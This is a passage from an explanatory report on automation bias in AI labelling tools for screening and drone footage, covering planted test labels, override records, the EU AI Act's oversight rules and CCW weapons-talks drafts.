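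Planted labels can also affect how much screeners trust the software. Screeners who know about them may mistake a surprising real alarm for a test. If the software normally produces 30 wrong labels a week, one more will hardly matter, but another 30 would double its apparent error rate and change the behaviour that the agency wants to measure. An agency should tell staff that planted labels exist, keep them rare and reveal each one immediately. In live targeting, a planted "military transport" label could lead to an attack on a bus, and there is no good reason to accept that risk when exercises can answer the same question.

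### What override records can show

An agency can learn something from ordinary screening, without planting test images, if the system records each label, the screener's answer and the time taken. The number of overrides alone isn't enough to tell whether screeners catch wrong labels. If the software gives 1,000 labels, 50 of them wrong, and screeners override 50, they may have caught every error or rejected 50 correct labels.

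To tell these cases apart, someone who can't see the label or the screener's answer has to check a random sample of both accepted and overridden labels, using better evidence if possible. If screeners keep changing "military transport" to "school bus" on footage from one camera, engineers have a reason to examine that camera. Very fast acceptances are also worth checking, since people in Matzen and colleagues' experiments accepted wrong boxes faster than they rejected them. But managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, because screeners can meet it by rejecting correct labels.

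### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article does not set a maximum rate of misidentification or prescribe an experiment. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, although warnings have had little effect in experiments.

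The article sets stricter rules for software that identifies people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The Act doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. The list of high-risk biometric uses excludes software that only checks whether travellers match their own passports.

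Baggage-screening software falls under separate rules for aviation security equipment. Article 102 of the AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for this equipment. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a purely military tool that labels buses in drone footage.

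The high-risk duties aren't yet in force either. An amending law, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as identifying people from a distance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Automation bias in weapons talks

For military tools, the most relevant international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023). According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It says states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This recommendation covers labelling tools, but the declaration isn't legally binding.

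Governments have also discussed automation bias under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of experts (the GGE on LAWS), states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", test systems in realistic simulations, train the people who operate them and provide understandable displays. The May 2025 version, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, used the wording "detect, correct or mitigate". A duty to detect automation bias would have been a clearer reason to test screeners with wrong labels.

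The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so it excludes software that labels a bus for an analyst, who then decides what it is. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a similar case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. The ICRC wants to limit such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The example is also a reason to test a labelling tool on frames showing vehicles whose use has changed.

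The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch had urged states, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, so the December wording may not have survived intact. Turkey said the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

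Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.
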